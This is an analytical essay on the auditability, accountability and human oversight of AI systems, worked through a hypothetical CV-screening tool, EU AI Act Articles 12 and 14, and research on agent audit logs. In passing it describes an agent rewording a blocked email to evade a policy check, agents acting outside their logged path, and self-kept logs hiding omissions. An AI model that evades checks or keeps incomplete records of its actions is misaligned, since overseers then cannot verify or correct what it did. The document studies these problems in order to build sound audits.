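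In English law, for example, a nominated decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. If the employer were an English public authority, a court could ask whether its recruiters had used the tool's scores as advice or had let the tool decide. It would look at the recruiters' instructions, what they saw on screen and how often they disagreed with the tool, and would not need to know how the model calculated a score. (Cobbe and colleagues borrow the law's approach and do not argue that its standards should bind private employers.)

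Verma and colleagues call reviewability an alternative conception of auditability and merge the two. For the CV tool, reviewability differs little from their own broad definition, since both cover the recruiters and the procurement file. It differs more from the Expert Group's wording, which covers only algorithms, data and design.

### Three test cases

Three versions of the CV tool show where the definitions differ. In the first, the provider has published the model for anyone to run, but nobody kept a record of the training data. In the second, nobody can explain how the model reaches its scores, but the logs and documents are complete. In the third, the employer's own staff can audit the whole tool, but a regulator can't audit any of it. *TEAS*, included in the table, is a proposed standard for AI in education, where vendors have the provider's role.

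| Definition | Open model, no record of training data | Unexplainable model, complete records | Open to staff, closed to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI glossary | Fails on data | Passes if testing counts as assessing the algorithm | Unclear, because "audit" implies independence |
| Waltersdorfer and colleagues | Depends on the question | Passes, except on questions about reasons | Passes for staff only |
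| Verma and colleagues | Fails on traceability of data | Passes | Fails |
| *TEAS* (2026) | Fails if the institution cannot examine sources | Fails, because reasoning must be open to inspection | Fails |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passes for claims with obtainable records | Passes for claims with obtainable records | Depends on who must be able to obtain the records |

With the open model, an auditor who has the month's applications could rerun all 2,000 and check the shortlisting rates, or change one detail of a CV and see whether the score changes. But the auditor could not verify a claim that the provider trained the model only on CVs whose owners had consented. Calling the tool auditable or unauditable therefore doesn't show which claims an auditor can check.

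A published system can also be less open than it looks. In 2023, the social media platform X released much of the code that selects posts for its users, and it updated the release in 2025. X said that outsiders could use the release to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested to what extent the release allows an audit. The repository has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it.

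They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. Many of these affect which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest. In a milder case, the code reduces the weight of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The published default is 0.75, but X can override it, so an auditor knows that the weight is reduced but not by how much. The release also includes 2023 code that the current system no longer uses. This old code contains 36 references to missing parameters, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for further gaps. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

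X's release differs from the imagined CV model, which anyone can run, but both support the conclusion that publication helps an auditor only with questions they can answer from the published material.

The sources are more evenly divided on whether an unexplainable model can be auditable. Under Verma and colleagues' definition, a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", but elsewhere in the same chapter they describe the lack of explainability as a significant barrier to auditing. These statements are compatible if explanations make audits easier without being necessary for all of them. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) take roughly this position in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, where they say that auditability *may* require explainability.

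The position works well for the CV tool. The auditor can calculate the impact ratio, check who reviewed each rejection and confirm which model version was running, all without understanding the model. The auditor cannot learn from the records why the tool rejected a particular woman. Resubmitting her CV without the career break would show whether the break affected the result, but this would only partly explain the rejection. If a criterion requires the employer to give the real reasons for each score, the tool is not auditable on that criterion. *TEAS* would classify the whole tool as unauditable. Its definition may suit a school that needs to know what assumptions about pupils are built into a tutoring system, but it is too strict for general use.

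The tool that only staff can audit exposes a loophole in the definition by Waltersdorfer and colleagues, which counts anyone authorised to examine the system as an auditor. If the employer decides who is authorised, it can refuse the regulator and still truthfully call the tool auditable. *TEAS* closes this loophole by requiring that inspection be possible through independent third parties, and not only through interfaces the vendor controls. It is clearer to say that the tool is auditable by its staff but lacks independent auditability, because this employer has to let an outside auditor in, whereas an employer with no logs has to start keeping them.

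### The argument from accountability

Why should anyone insist on auditability? Nian and colleagues answer that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Their argument is about agents, but nothing in it is peculiar to them, and it can be set out in four premises:

1. Holding someone accountable for what a system did requires determining whether the action complied with a policy and, if it did not, who was responsible.
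2. Nobody can determine these things without trustworthy evidence of what happened.
3. The evidence will be available only if the system produces, preserves and exposes it.
4. A system that produces, preserves and exposes enough such evidence is auditable.

It follows that where there is no auditability there is no accountability.

The fourth premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. In the formal framework of *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, an authority uses the evidence it holds to judge each actor. If an action was permitted only because of circumstances at the time, the actor can rely on those circumstances later only if they logged them. Suppose a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because the post was filled that morning. Without a record of when it was filled, the authority can't distinguish the rejection from carelessness.

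The third premise is weaker because evidence about the CV tool can come from outside it. Rejected applicants keep their emails, and a journalist can submit matched pairs of CVs. These methods can show that the tool treats women worse, but not whether a recruiter looked at a particular application on 12 March. So the premise is plausible for conduct inside an organisation and false for some patterns that outsiders can observe. A defender could save the premise by calling a system auditable whenever evidence about it is available from any source, but the premise would then be nearly trivial and would no longer give the employer a reason to keep logs.

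If the argument's premises hold, auditability is necessary for accountability, but it is not sufficient. Cobbe and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's model, in which an *actor* gives an account to a *forum*, such as a court or regulator, that can discuss it and impose consequences. An employer with perfect records but no regulator, court or works council to answer to is auditable but not accountable. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also call auditability required but not sufficient for responsible use. They place it mainly before deployment, as a check on conformity, and place accountability afterwards. Nian and colleagues are concerned with what an auditor can reconstruct after the system has acted. A tool could pass the check before deployment and still leave an auditor nothing to examine afterwards.

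Nian and colleagues reply to three arguments that auditability is unnecessary. The first is that ordinary monitoring dashboards are enough. A dashboard could show the employer that the tool sent 1,472 rejections, but perhaps not who approved them or whether anyone had edited the figures. The second is that it is better to block bad actions than to investigate them. The employer could program the tool to send nothing until a recruiter clicks "confirm", which would prevent some errors, but someone would still have to find out what happened when a bad rejection got through. The third is that better-behaved models will make audits less important. Even a faultless model would not help if the employer gave it the wrong job description, and without records nobody could tell that this had happened.

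They report that their own tool for checking and recording an agent's actions added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That is encouraging for computing time, but it doesn't include the time people spend writing, keeping and reading the records, which is probably the larger expense for an employer.

### Strict liability

The first premise is open to a legal objection. Under strict liability, a person can owe compensation without having been at fault. Many legal systems apply this rule to keepers of dangerous animals, so a court need not establish how carefully the owner locked the cage. A legislature could likewise require employers to compensate every qualified applicant whom their hiring tools wrongly reject, however diligent the recruiters were. The employer would then bear responsibility without anyone needing the review log.

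Strict liability still requires some evidence, but this is a weak defence of full auditability because the evidence required is far less than the argument called for. The applicant must show that she applied, that the tool rejected her and that she was qualified. If the employer deletes its applications every night, she may be unable to prove that she was qualified, but she may have most of the evidence in her own inbox.

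Strict liability determines who pays for a harm but doesn't require anyone to explain it. In Bovens's model, the forum hears what happened and why, and can then demand changes. An employer that simply pays never has to find out whether the model or the recruiters failed. But when it tries to recover the money from the provider, the provider will blame the recruiters, and someone will have to reconstruct what happened.

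The objection therefore refutes the slogan but not a narrower claim. A court can make someone pay for a bad outcome with very little auditability, but it cannot judge their conduct without evidence of what they did. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues note that a verdict on whether an agent followed a policy does not settle who is legally responsible.

### Power's thesis

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a different worry in *The Audit Explosion* and *The Audit Society*, decades before most of this literature. According to a summary by the London School of Economics, where Power is a professor, governments had moved from directing organisations to supervising them through regulators and the organisations' own controls. Organisations introduced quantitative measures of performance to become "auditable", and the measures changed how they worked. Verma and colleagues quote a 1996 paper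 in which Power calls audit "an active process of making things auditable", so on this view people create auditability rather than finding it already there.

Suppose an auditor tells the employer that it cannot prove its recruiters read the rejected CVs. The employer then requires each CV to stay open for at least a minute, and the software logs the time. Recruiters with 70 rejections a day soon learn to open a CV, answer an email and come back to click "confirm". The log is now complete and accurate, and the tool scores better on every definition above. The reviews are no better, and may be worse, since the rule takes more than 24 hours of recruiters' time a month.

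None of this contradicts the four premises. Power's thesis is compatible with auditability being necessary for accountability, but it undermines the inference, which legislators and standards bodies are tempted to make, that more auditability will therefore bring more accountability. An organisation can become more auditable and less accountable if producing the file displaces the work that the file is supposed to document.

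One reply is to choose evidence that is harder to stage. Zhao and colleagues' rule that a claim must specify who writes each record helps with this, because a log that recruiters generate by clicking is weaker evidence of scrutiny than a record they do not control. The auditor could ask an experienced colleague to reread a sample of the rejected CVs, then compare the colleague's decisions with the recruiters'. Recruiters could adapt to that too, but reading the CVs carefully may be the easiest way to match the colleague's decisions. The reply works only as long as the auditor keeps checking the quality of the reviews and does not settle for a form confirming that the colleague reread the sample.

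Power has also qualified the thesis. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticisms of it, including one about how the effects of auditing persist and change. His answer is a model in which the audit trail shapes the organisation that produces it. When setting out that model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) concluded that accounting and auditing "are not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing". A requirement that recruiters write one sentence on why each applicant was unsuitable could have either effect. Some recruiters would paste the same sentence 70 times a day, while others would notice, as they tried to write it, that they had no reason for judging the applicant unsuitable.

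## Which records make a claim about a system checkable

An employer that expects to defend its CV-screening tool next year has to decide now what to log, because an auditor cannot recover details the employer did not record. Nian and colleagues define auditability for a period of a system's operation. To decide what to log, they start from the verdict an auditor will have to give and work back to the records needed to reach it.

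### Five parts of a verdict

On this account, a defensible verdict identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability, which has two metrics.

| Dimension | Question about a rejection | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the tool send, and to whom? | Share of relevant actions in the record (coverage); share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action (fidelity) |
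| Lifecycle coverage | Was this the tool's first result or a rerun? | Share of phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the rejection follow the review policy? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who approved it, and on whose instructions? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
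| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the log unnoticed? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A single metric can mislead. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries has full coverage and very low fidelity. A record with 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand, because phases differ in length.

Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious of the five. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent emails a customer's data after a person approves the message. The log does not show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent then reworded it. Without those entries, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or the agent had evaded the check.

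Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes, so editing an entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, the entries also have digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them. An organisation cannot add this protection retrospectively. If the employer signs its March log in June, the signature doesn't show whether anyone edited the log in April or May.

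The formal definition of auditability puts thresholds on seven of the ten metrics. A period of operation *X* with record *L* is auditable for a set of policies if coverage (ACR(*X*, *L*) ≥ τ), fidelity, the share of phases, the share of decidable policies, the share of complete responsibility chains and the level of integrity each meet a minimum, and the total length of the missing phases does not exceed a maximum. The other three metrics describe how slow or laborious the audit will be, not whether it is possible.

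The definition uses shares, so it can hide an important gap. If an employer has ten policies and sets the minimum decidable share at 90%, March can count as auditable even if the auditor can't reach a verdict on the one policy applicants complain about. Nian and colleagues set a stricter condition for accountability. The auditor must be able to reach a verdict on every relevant policy and trace each violation to whoever was responsible.

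### The missing reviewer field

Suppose the CV tool's log for March lists all 1,472 rejections, each with the applicant, score, model version and time of sending, but has no field for the reviewer. If the relevant actions are the rejections, coverage is 100%. If the reviewer is the only one of five necessary fields that is missing, fidelity is 80%. Despite these good scores, the policy "a person reviews every rejection" is undecidable for the whole month.

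Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires, *S* the steps whose records could help to decide it, and *R*(*s*) the fields about step *s* that the auditor can recover. The record can decide the policy only if the recovered fields, taken together, include everything in *F*:

*F* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*s*), over all *s* in *S*

If some field *f* is in *F* but not in *R*(*s*) for any step, the inclusion fails and the verdict is ⊥ (undecidable). The condition doesn't depend on the number of log entries, so an employer that logged two million rejections without recording a reviewer would get the same verdict as one that logged 1,472.

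The reviewer's name can be recorded outside the rejection entry. If a separate system recorded who approved each rejection, and the auditor can match its entries to the emails, those approval steps belong to *S* and the gap is closed.

The paper describes this as "not a deep result", since it follows almost immediately from what it means for a field to be required. The condition is also slightly too strict, because a missing required field always rules out a finding of compliance but does not always rule out a finding of violation. For example, a policy might require a named recruiter to approve each rejection and forbid sending a rejection within an hour of the application. If the log shows a rejection email after ten minutes, the auditor can report a violation without knowing the recruiter's name, but on a literal reading of the condition the policy is still undecidable.

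### Three bodies of evidence from one research group

Nian and colleagues try to determine whether the gap is real and whether it is practical for developers to close it. They conduct three studies, one of code before deployment, one of a running system, and one of what an auditor can recover afterwards.

The code study used Agent Audit, a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in agent software without running it. In six prominent open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The study treats security as a prerequisite for auditability, since an intruder who can misuse a tool can also corrupt the record of its use. But the scan did not measure logging, and a project's security does not determine how much it records.

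It is also hard to treat the count of 617 findings as a "lower bound", as Nian and colleagues do, because many may be false alarms. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins, so the rate may not be the same for the six projects.

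The 8.3-millisecond delay comes from the running-system study of a program called Aegis. Aegis intercepts each action an agent is about to take, checks it against the policies, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It then writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision, which is level 3 integrity. Of 1,000 consecutive interceptions, 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. This is good evidence that detailed records need not slow a system down, at least in the settings tested. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate it would needlessly hold up about 18 of the CV tool's rejections each month, which seems tolerable. Aegis does less well on responsibility, because it records which component acted but not the full chain of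 instructions behind the action.

The recovery experiments tested the case where the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor who holds the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test that removed every agent identifier, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for rival methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is simple accuracy, the method did about as well as chance. However, the rivals' lower scores suggest that the measure is harder to do well on than simple accuracy.

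At best, the method identifies who wrote something, which doesn't establish compliance. For example, it might show which agent drafted a rejection letter, but not whether a recruiter had read the CV. Nian and colleagues also tested only accidental damage, such as redaction and scrambled boundaries, and not deliberate attacks on the signal.

The group built all three tools itself and tested them separately. Nobody has yet used the framework for its purpose, which is to measure one deployed system on all five dimensions and produce a complete verdict.

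### From single actions to whole claims

The employer's claim covers 1,472 rejections, so a verdict on one of them does not settle it. Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, extend the framework to such claims. The parties must agree on all four parts of an auditable claim (policy, scope, records and decision rule) before anyone examines the evidence. Otherwise, an employer that had already seen its log could define "review" as whatever the log contained. The idea comes from professional assurance, where practitioners must consider whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept an engagement.

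For a claim that every action met a policy, the decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- *Supported*, if there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action conformed.
- *Contradicted*, if the records establish that at least one action violated the policy. Where the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
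- *Undecidable* in all other cases, and the auditor then names the record that is missing.

If the CV tool's log had a reviewer field with a valid review for 1,400 of the 1,472 rejections (95.1%), the other 72 would have no review on record. The log would not support the claim "a recruiter reviewed every rejection in March", but it would not show on its own that the claim is false.

If the log captured every review, a rejection with no entry was not reviewed, and even one such rejection is enough to make the verdict *contradicted*. If the log could have lost entries, the verdict is *undecidable*, because the recruiters may have reviewed all 72 rejections even though the log doesn't show it.

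Seventy-two rejections are about one day's work. If they all date from 12 March, the log server may have been down that day, or the recruiter may have been ill while the tool carried on sending. Either would leave the same gap in the log, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as the server's maintenance history. If an outage covered all 72, the auditor would be unable to tell whether the claim is true. If it covered only 71, and the log was complete when the remaining one was sent, that rejection would contradict the claim.

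The verdict on the employer's claim is not "95% supported", but the employer could have made the more modest claim that recruiters reviewed at least 95% of March's rejections. That claim is true whatever happened to the other 72 rejections, provided that the 1,400 reviews and the total of 1,472 are reliable.

This is stricter than accounting practice, where auditors work with samples and can treat small errors as immaterial. Zhao and colleagues adopt neither idea. Their strictness suits a claim that contains the word "every", but "contradicted" can then describe one lapse or a thousand, so an auditor should also report the number of lapses.

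### The email case

Zhao and colleagues apply these verdicts to their invented firm, whose narrowed claim covers the external emails with attachments that its agent sent in March. Under the firm's policy, each email needs a "grant", which is a permission issued by an authorization server. A signed-in person must approve the grant in advance, and it must name the recipient and the exact attachment. Three records exist, each with a different writer: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

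At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. The auditor cannot tell from this whether the claim is true, because a configuration shows what an agent could do, not what it sent.

The auditor then obtains the logs, and all three match for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. That email complied, but the claim is true only if every other delivery in March also matches a grant.

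Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that someone apparently clicked in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant and therefore contradicts the claim. The click does not count as a grant because the agent's own interface recorded it and nothing tied it to a permission for that recipient and file. The verdict is only that the email broke the policy, and the user may well have wanted to send it.

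A third email also has no grant on record, but the server had lost that hour's log in a storage migration. An auditor can't tell whether this email was a violation, so reporting one would be a mistake. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping. Someone who read only the agent's log would find no grant for either of these emails and might treat them alike.

In the last part of the case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every check succeeds. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so identifying the sender requires another record.

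### Why a signed log can be incomplete

A signature authenticates the entries in a log, but it is not evidence that the log records every event. Financial auditors make the same distinction when they test for *occurrence* (the recorded transactions happened) and *completeness* (all the transactions were recorded).

The CV tool's log for March lists 1,472 rejections, each with a review, and every signature verifies. Those may be all the rejections the tool sent, or it may have sent eight more that it never logged and no recruiter saw. The log would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell whether every rejection was reviewed. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong if the tool sent the extra eight, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a reliable decision rule has to return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove that no reliable rule can support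 such a claim if an unrecorded violation would leave all the independent records the rule reads unchanged. More signatures do not help, because an unlogged event leaves no entry to sign.

The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. If another team runs the mail server and its log shows 1,480 rejection emails, the auditor knows that eight are missing from the tool's log. The tool's coverage is then 99.5%. The coverage metric of Nian and colleagues divides the number of recorded actions by the number that took place, which is difficult in practice because the second number can't be obtained from the tool's log. A coverage of 100% for the CV tool is justified only if someone has counted the rejections independently.

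Approvals also need a second writer. If the employer's screening team records its own reviews, the 1,400 entries do not suffice under this model, because the auditor cannot rule out that the team recorded approvals nobody gave. Each approval must also cover the details that matter, which for the CV tool means the particular applicant. A recruiter's click on "approve all" is enough only if the record lists each applicant in the batch.

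A little experimental evidence supports keeping a second record. Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, which planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that the software running an agent kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the direction of the result is consistent with the proof.

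The proofs depend on a model that assumes the independent writer is accurate and the auditee may omit its own actions but never invents any. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A mail server's log establishes completeness only if the tool has no other way to send email. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records in the email case themselves, without running an agent. As a proper test, they propose planting known violations, deleting fields or whole records, re-signing the shortened logs, and counting how often the method gives the right verdict.

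### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act's logging rule is much less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to how the provider monitors the system after release and the deployer monitors its operation.

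The article's list of minimum contents includes the identity of the people who verified the results, which is almost exactly the field missing from the CV tool's log. But the list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The article specifies no fields for hiring tools.

Zhao and colleagues object that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. They describe the article correctly, but their criticism is less persuasive because a law that covers many kinds of high-risk system could hardly list the right fields for each. Such detail belongs more naturally in technical standards.

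### The draft logging standards

Two standards are in preparation. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps it to the AI Act. Through this mapping, a provider that follows the European standard could gain the presumption of conformity.

Neither the international standard nor the European standard was final in late September 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues list the international standard at the final-draft stage and the European standard as "under approval".

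*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the international draft as it stood in December 2025. The draft required logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when users or operators intervened. Entries were to include times, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. The draft offered a sample data structure but did not require a fixed schema.

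A recruiter who reads a CV, agrees with the CV tool's rejection and clicks "confirm" has arguably not "intervened". A provider that interpreted the word this narrowly would log only the rejections that recruiters overturned, although the employer's claim is about the ones they confirmed.

The European draft does not obviously fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, circulated this version of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment in May. In its table of contents, the heading "Natural persons involved in review" appears only under remote biometric identification. Other providers must identify the events worth logging for their own systems. A careful provider would recognise unreviewed rejections as a risk and record who reviewed what. If the final text keeps this structure, a less careful provider might satisfy the standard with a tool whose log cannot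 show that anyone reviewed its decisions.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the delayed AI standards. A draft that receives a positive response at the comment stage skips the formal vote, and comments from that stage go into the next version, so critics may have to wait for a correction.

A draft on AI agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues note that its seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect. An auditor with only those fields could learn that an agent asked to send an email, but not to whom.

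### Rules that a machine cannot check

Nian and colleagues limit their framework to "structural" policies, which a machine can check against the record, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. They leave open how to handle rules about meaning, and give the example of a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. One might object that this excludes most of what people care about, such as whether a recruiter considered a rejected applicant fairly, which no log records.

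The objection holds for the metrics. The share of decidable policies counts only the structural policies in the chosen set, and is 100% by convention if that set is empty. An employer with the policies "consider each applicant fairly" and "click confirm before sending" could score 100% by logging the clicks, because the first policy is not counted. The score is therefore of little use for comparing employers unless they are all assessed against the same policies.

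The missing-field result holds up better, because people need evidence too. An experienced recruiter judging whether a rejection was fair would need the CV, the job description and preferably the reason given at the time. If the employer had deleted the CVs, even an expert could not make that judgment. But a complete file no longer guarantees a verdict, since two experienced recruiters could read the same file and disagree.

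Structural rules can also refute claims about meaning, though they cannot establish them. If a complete log shows that the recruiter never opened an application, the recruiter did not consider it fairly. If the log shows the application open for four minutes, the recruiter may or may not have considered it fairly. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and list what an approver understood as something that cannot be determined even when every record is present. With the right fields and a second writer, the employer could use its records to show that a recruiter approved each of the 1,472 rejections before the email went out, but not that the recruiter would have noticed a bad one.

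## What it means for a system to be overseeable

How the provider designed the CV tool partly determines whether a recruiter could notice a bad rejection and stop it in time. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The Digital Omnibus delayed this duty but did not change its wording.

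### What Article 14 requires

The purpose of oversight under the article is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

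- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". Remote biometric identification, unlike hiring tools, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

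A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but the safe state for software that processes applications is less obvious. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list this among the difficulties of overseeing systems that match applicants to jobs in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar. If a recruiter stops a CV-scoring tool halfway through a batch, the unsent rejections can wait, but applicants whose CVs the tool has not yet scored may miss the interviews.

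The article also doesn't explain how good oversight must be to count as effective. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidance. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. This reading fits the text, which concerns what overseers are able to do. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also cites the draft guidelines in support, but under those guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

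### Oversight, a person in the loop, and control

Human oversight is something people do, while overseeability is whether the system and its setting allow them to do it. A recruitment tool can be overseeable even when the recruiter is ill and nobody is overseeing it, and a recruiter can try to oversee a tool that gives her no means of doing so. Langer and colleagues' seminar made a similar distinction, treating training, design and organisational conditions as things that make oversight effective but are not themselves oversight.

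Overseeability depends partly on the setting. The same software could be overseeable at an employer with five recruiters but not at one with a single recruiter, so a provider alone cannot guarantee it.

A person "in the loop" approves the system's output, and a person "on the loop" monitors the process and can intervene. These terms, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used at the seminar, describe someone's place in the workflow, but not what that person can see or whether anyone will act on an objection.

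Controllability is narrower than overseeability because it concerns whether the system responds when someone tries to steer or stop it. If the CV tool shows recruiters only names and verdicts, a working stop button makes it controllable, but nobody would know when to press the button.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

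*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An "override" button that adds a note to the file after the rejection has gone out is a "pseudo-option" and does not count. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, but not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through. An overseer may lack it because of exhaustion or a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must reduce unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to reduce unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

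The conditions depend on different parties. For the CV tool, the division might look like this:

| Condition | Provider | Employer | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A control that cancels a rejection before the email goes out | Permission to use it | Skill in using it |
| Epistemic access | A screen with the CV, the score and the reasons for it | Training and enough time | Knowledge of the job |
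| Self-control | Features that help to maintain attention | A reasonable workload and varied duties | Alertness and self-discipline |
| Fitting intentions | Little | Targets that do not penalise reversals | Willingness to correct the tool |

Sterz and colleagues' chart links technical design only to causal power and epistemic access, which seems to understate what a provider can do. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes X-ray screening software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments to keep operators attentive. A CV-screening tool could insert obviously bad rejections in the same way, as long as it never sent them to applicants.

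Most of the conditions have a counterpart in the AI Act. Being able to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and being able to understand it and interpret its output corresponds to epistemic access. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the Act regulates conduct, although its penalties give people a reason to comply.

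The comparison also shows that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but omits its input. Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 41 and the explanation "14-month gap in employment". She can interpret that output correctly, but unless she can also see the CV, she won't know if the tool misread a date.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Two assessors could therefore apply the conditions to the same recruiter and disagree. The conditions also do not guarantee a good result, since a well-informed, well-meaning recruiter with plenty of time can still misjudge an applicant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. This outcome measure is closer to what applicants care about, but it requires tests or experience,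 whereas an employer can check whether the conditions are met before rejecting anyone.

The agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, two of whom, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

### Who oversees what

Gaube and colleagues separate the *task layer*, where people and software do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. Each layer has its own task, staff and organisation, and often its own technology. The layers consist of roles, so one person can belong to both. A recruiter who uses the CV tool to choose applicants is part of the task layer, and she joins the oversight layer when she checks whether the tool has treated someone unfairly.

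They divide oversight into three kinds. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers watch for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Their hiring example is an invented system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager sees a warning when a transcript looks unreliable, and can then ignore the score. A technician monitors scores by group and can switch off the scoring module. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and they can also switch off the module.

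The CV tool needs the same division of labour. A recruiter who reviews rejections one at a time might find each defensible and never notice that the tool shortlists 21% of women and 30% of men. Someone watching the monthly rates would see the gap but could not tell which of the 632 rejected women deserved an interview.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that relevant information be available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires a capable overseer and a feasible action. The researchers turned this framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. That result is useful for planning, but because the researchers completed the templates themselves, it does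 not show that employers who use the template oversee their systems any better.

### Four versions of the CV tool

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman on 12 March and an auditor arrives in June. What happens to her and what the auditor can find out depend on different properties of the tool.

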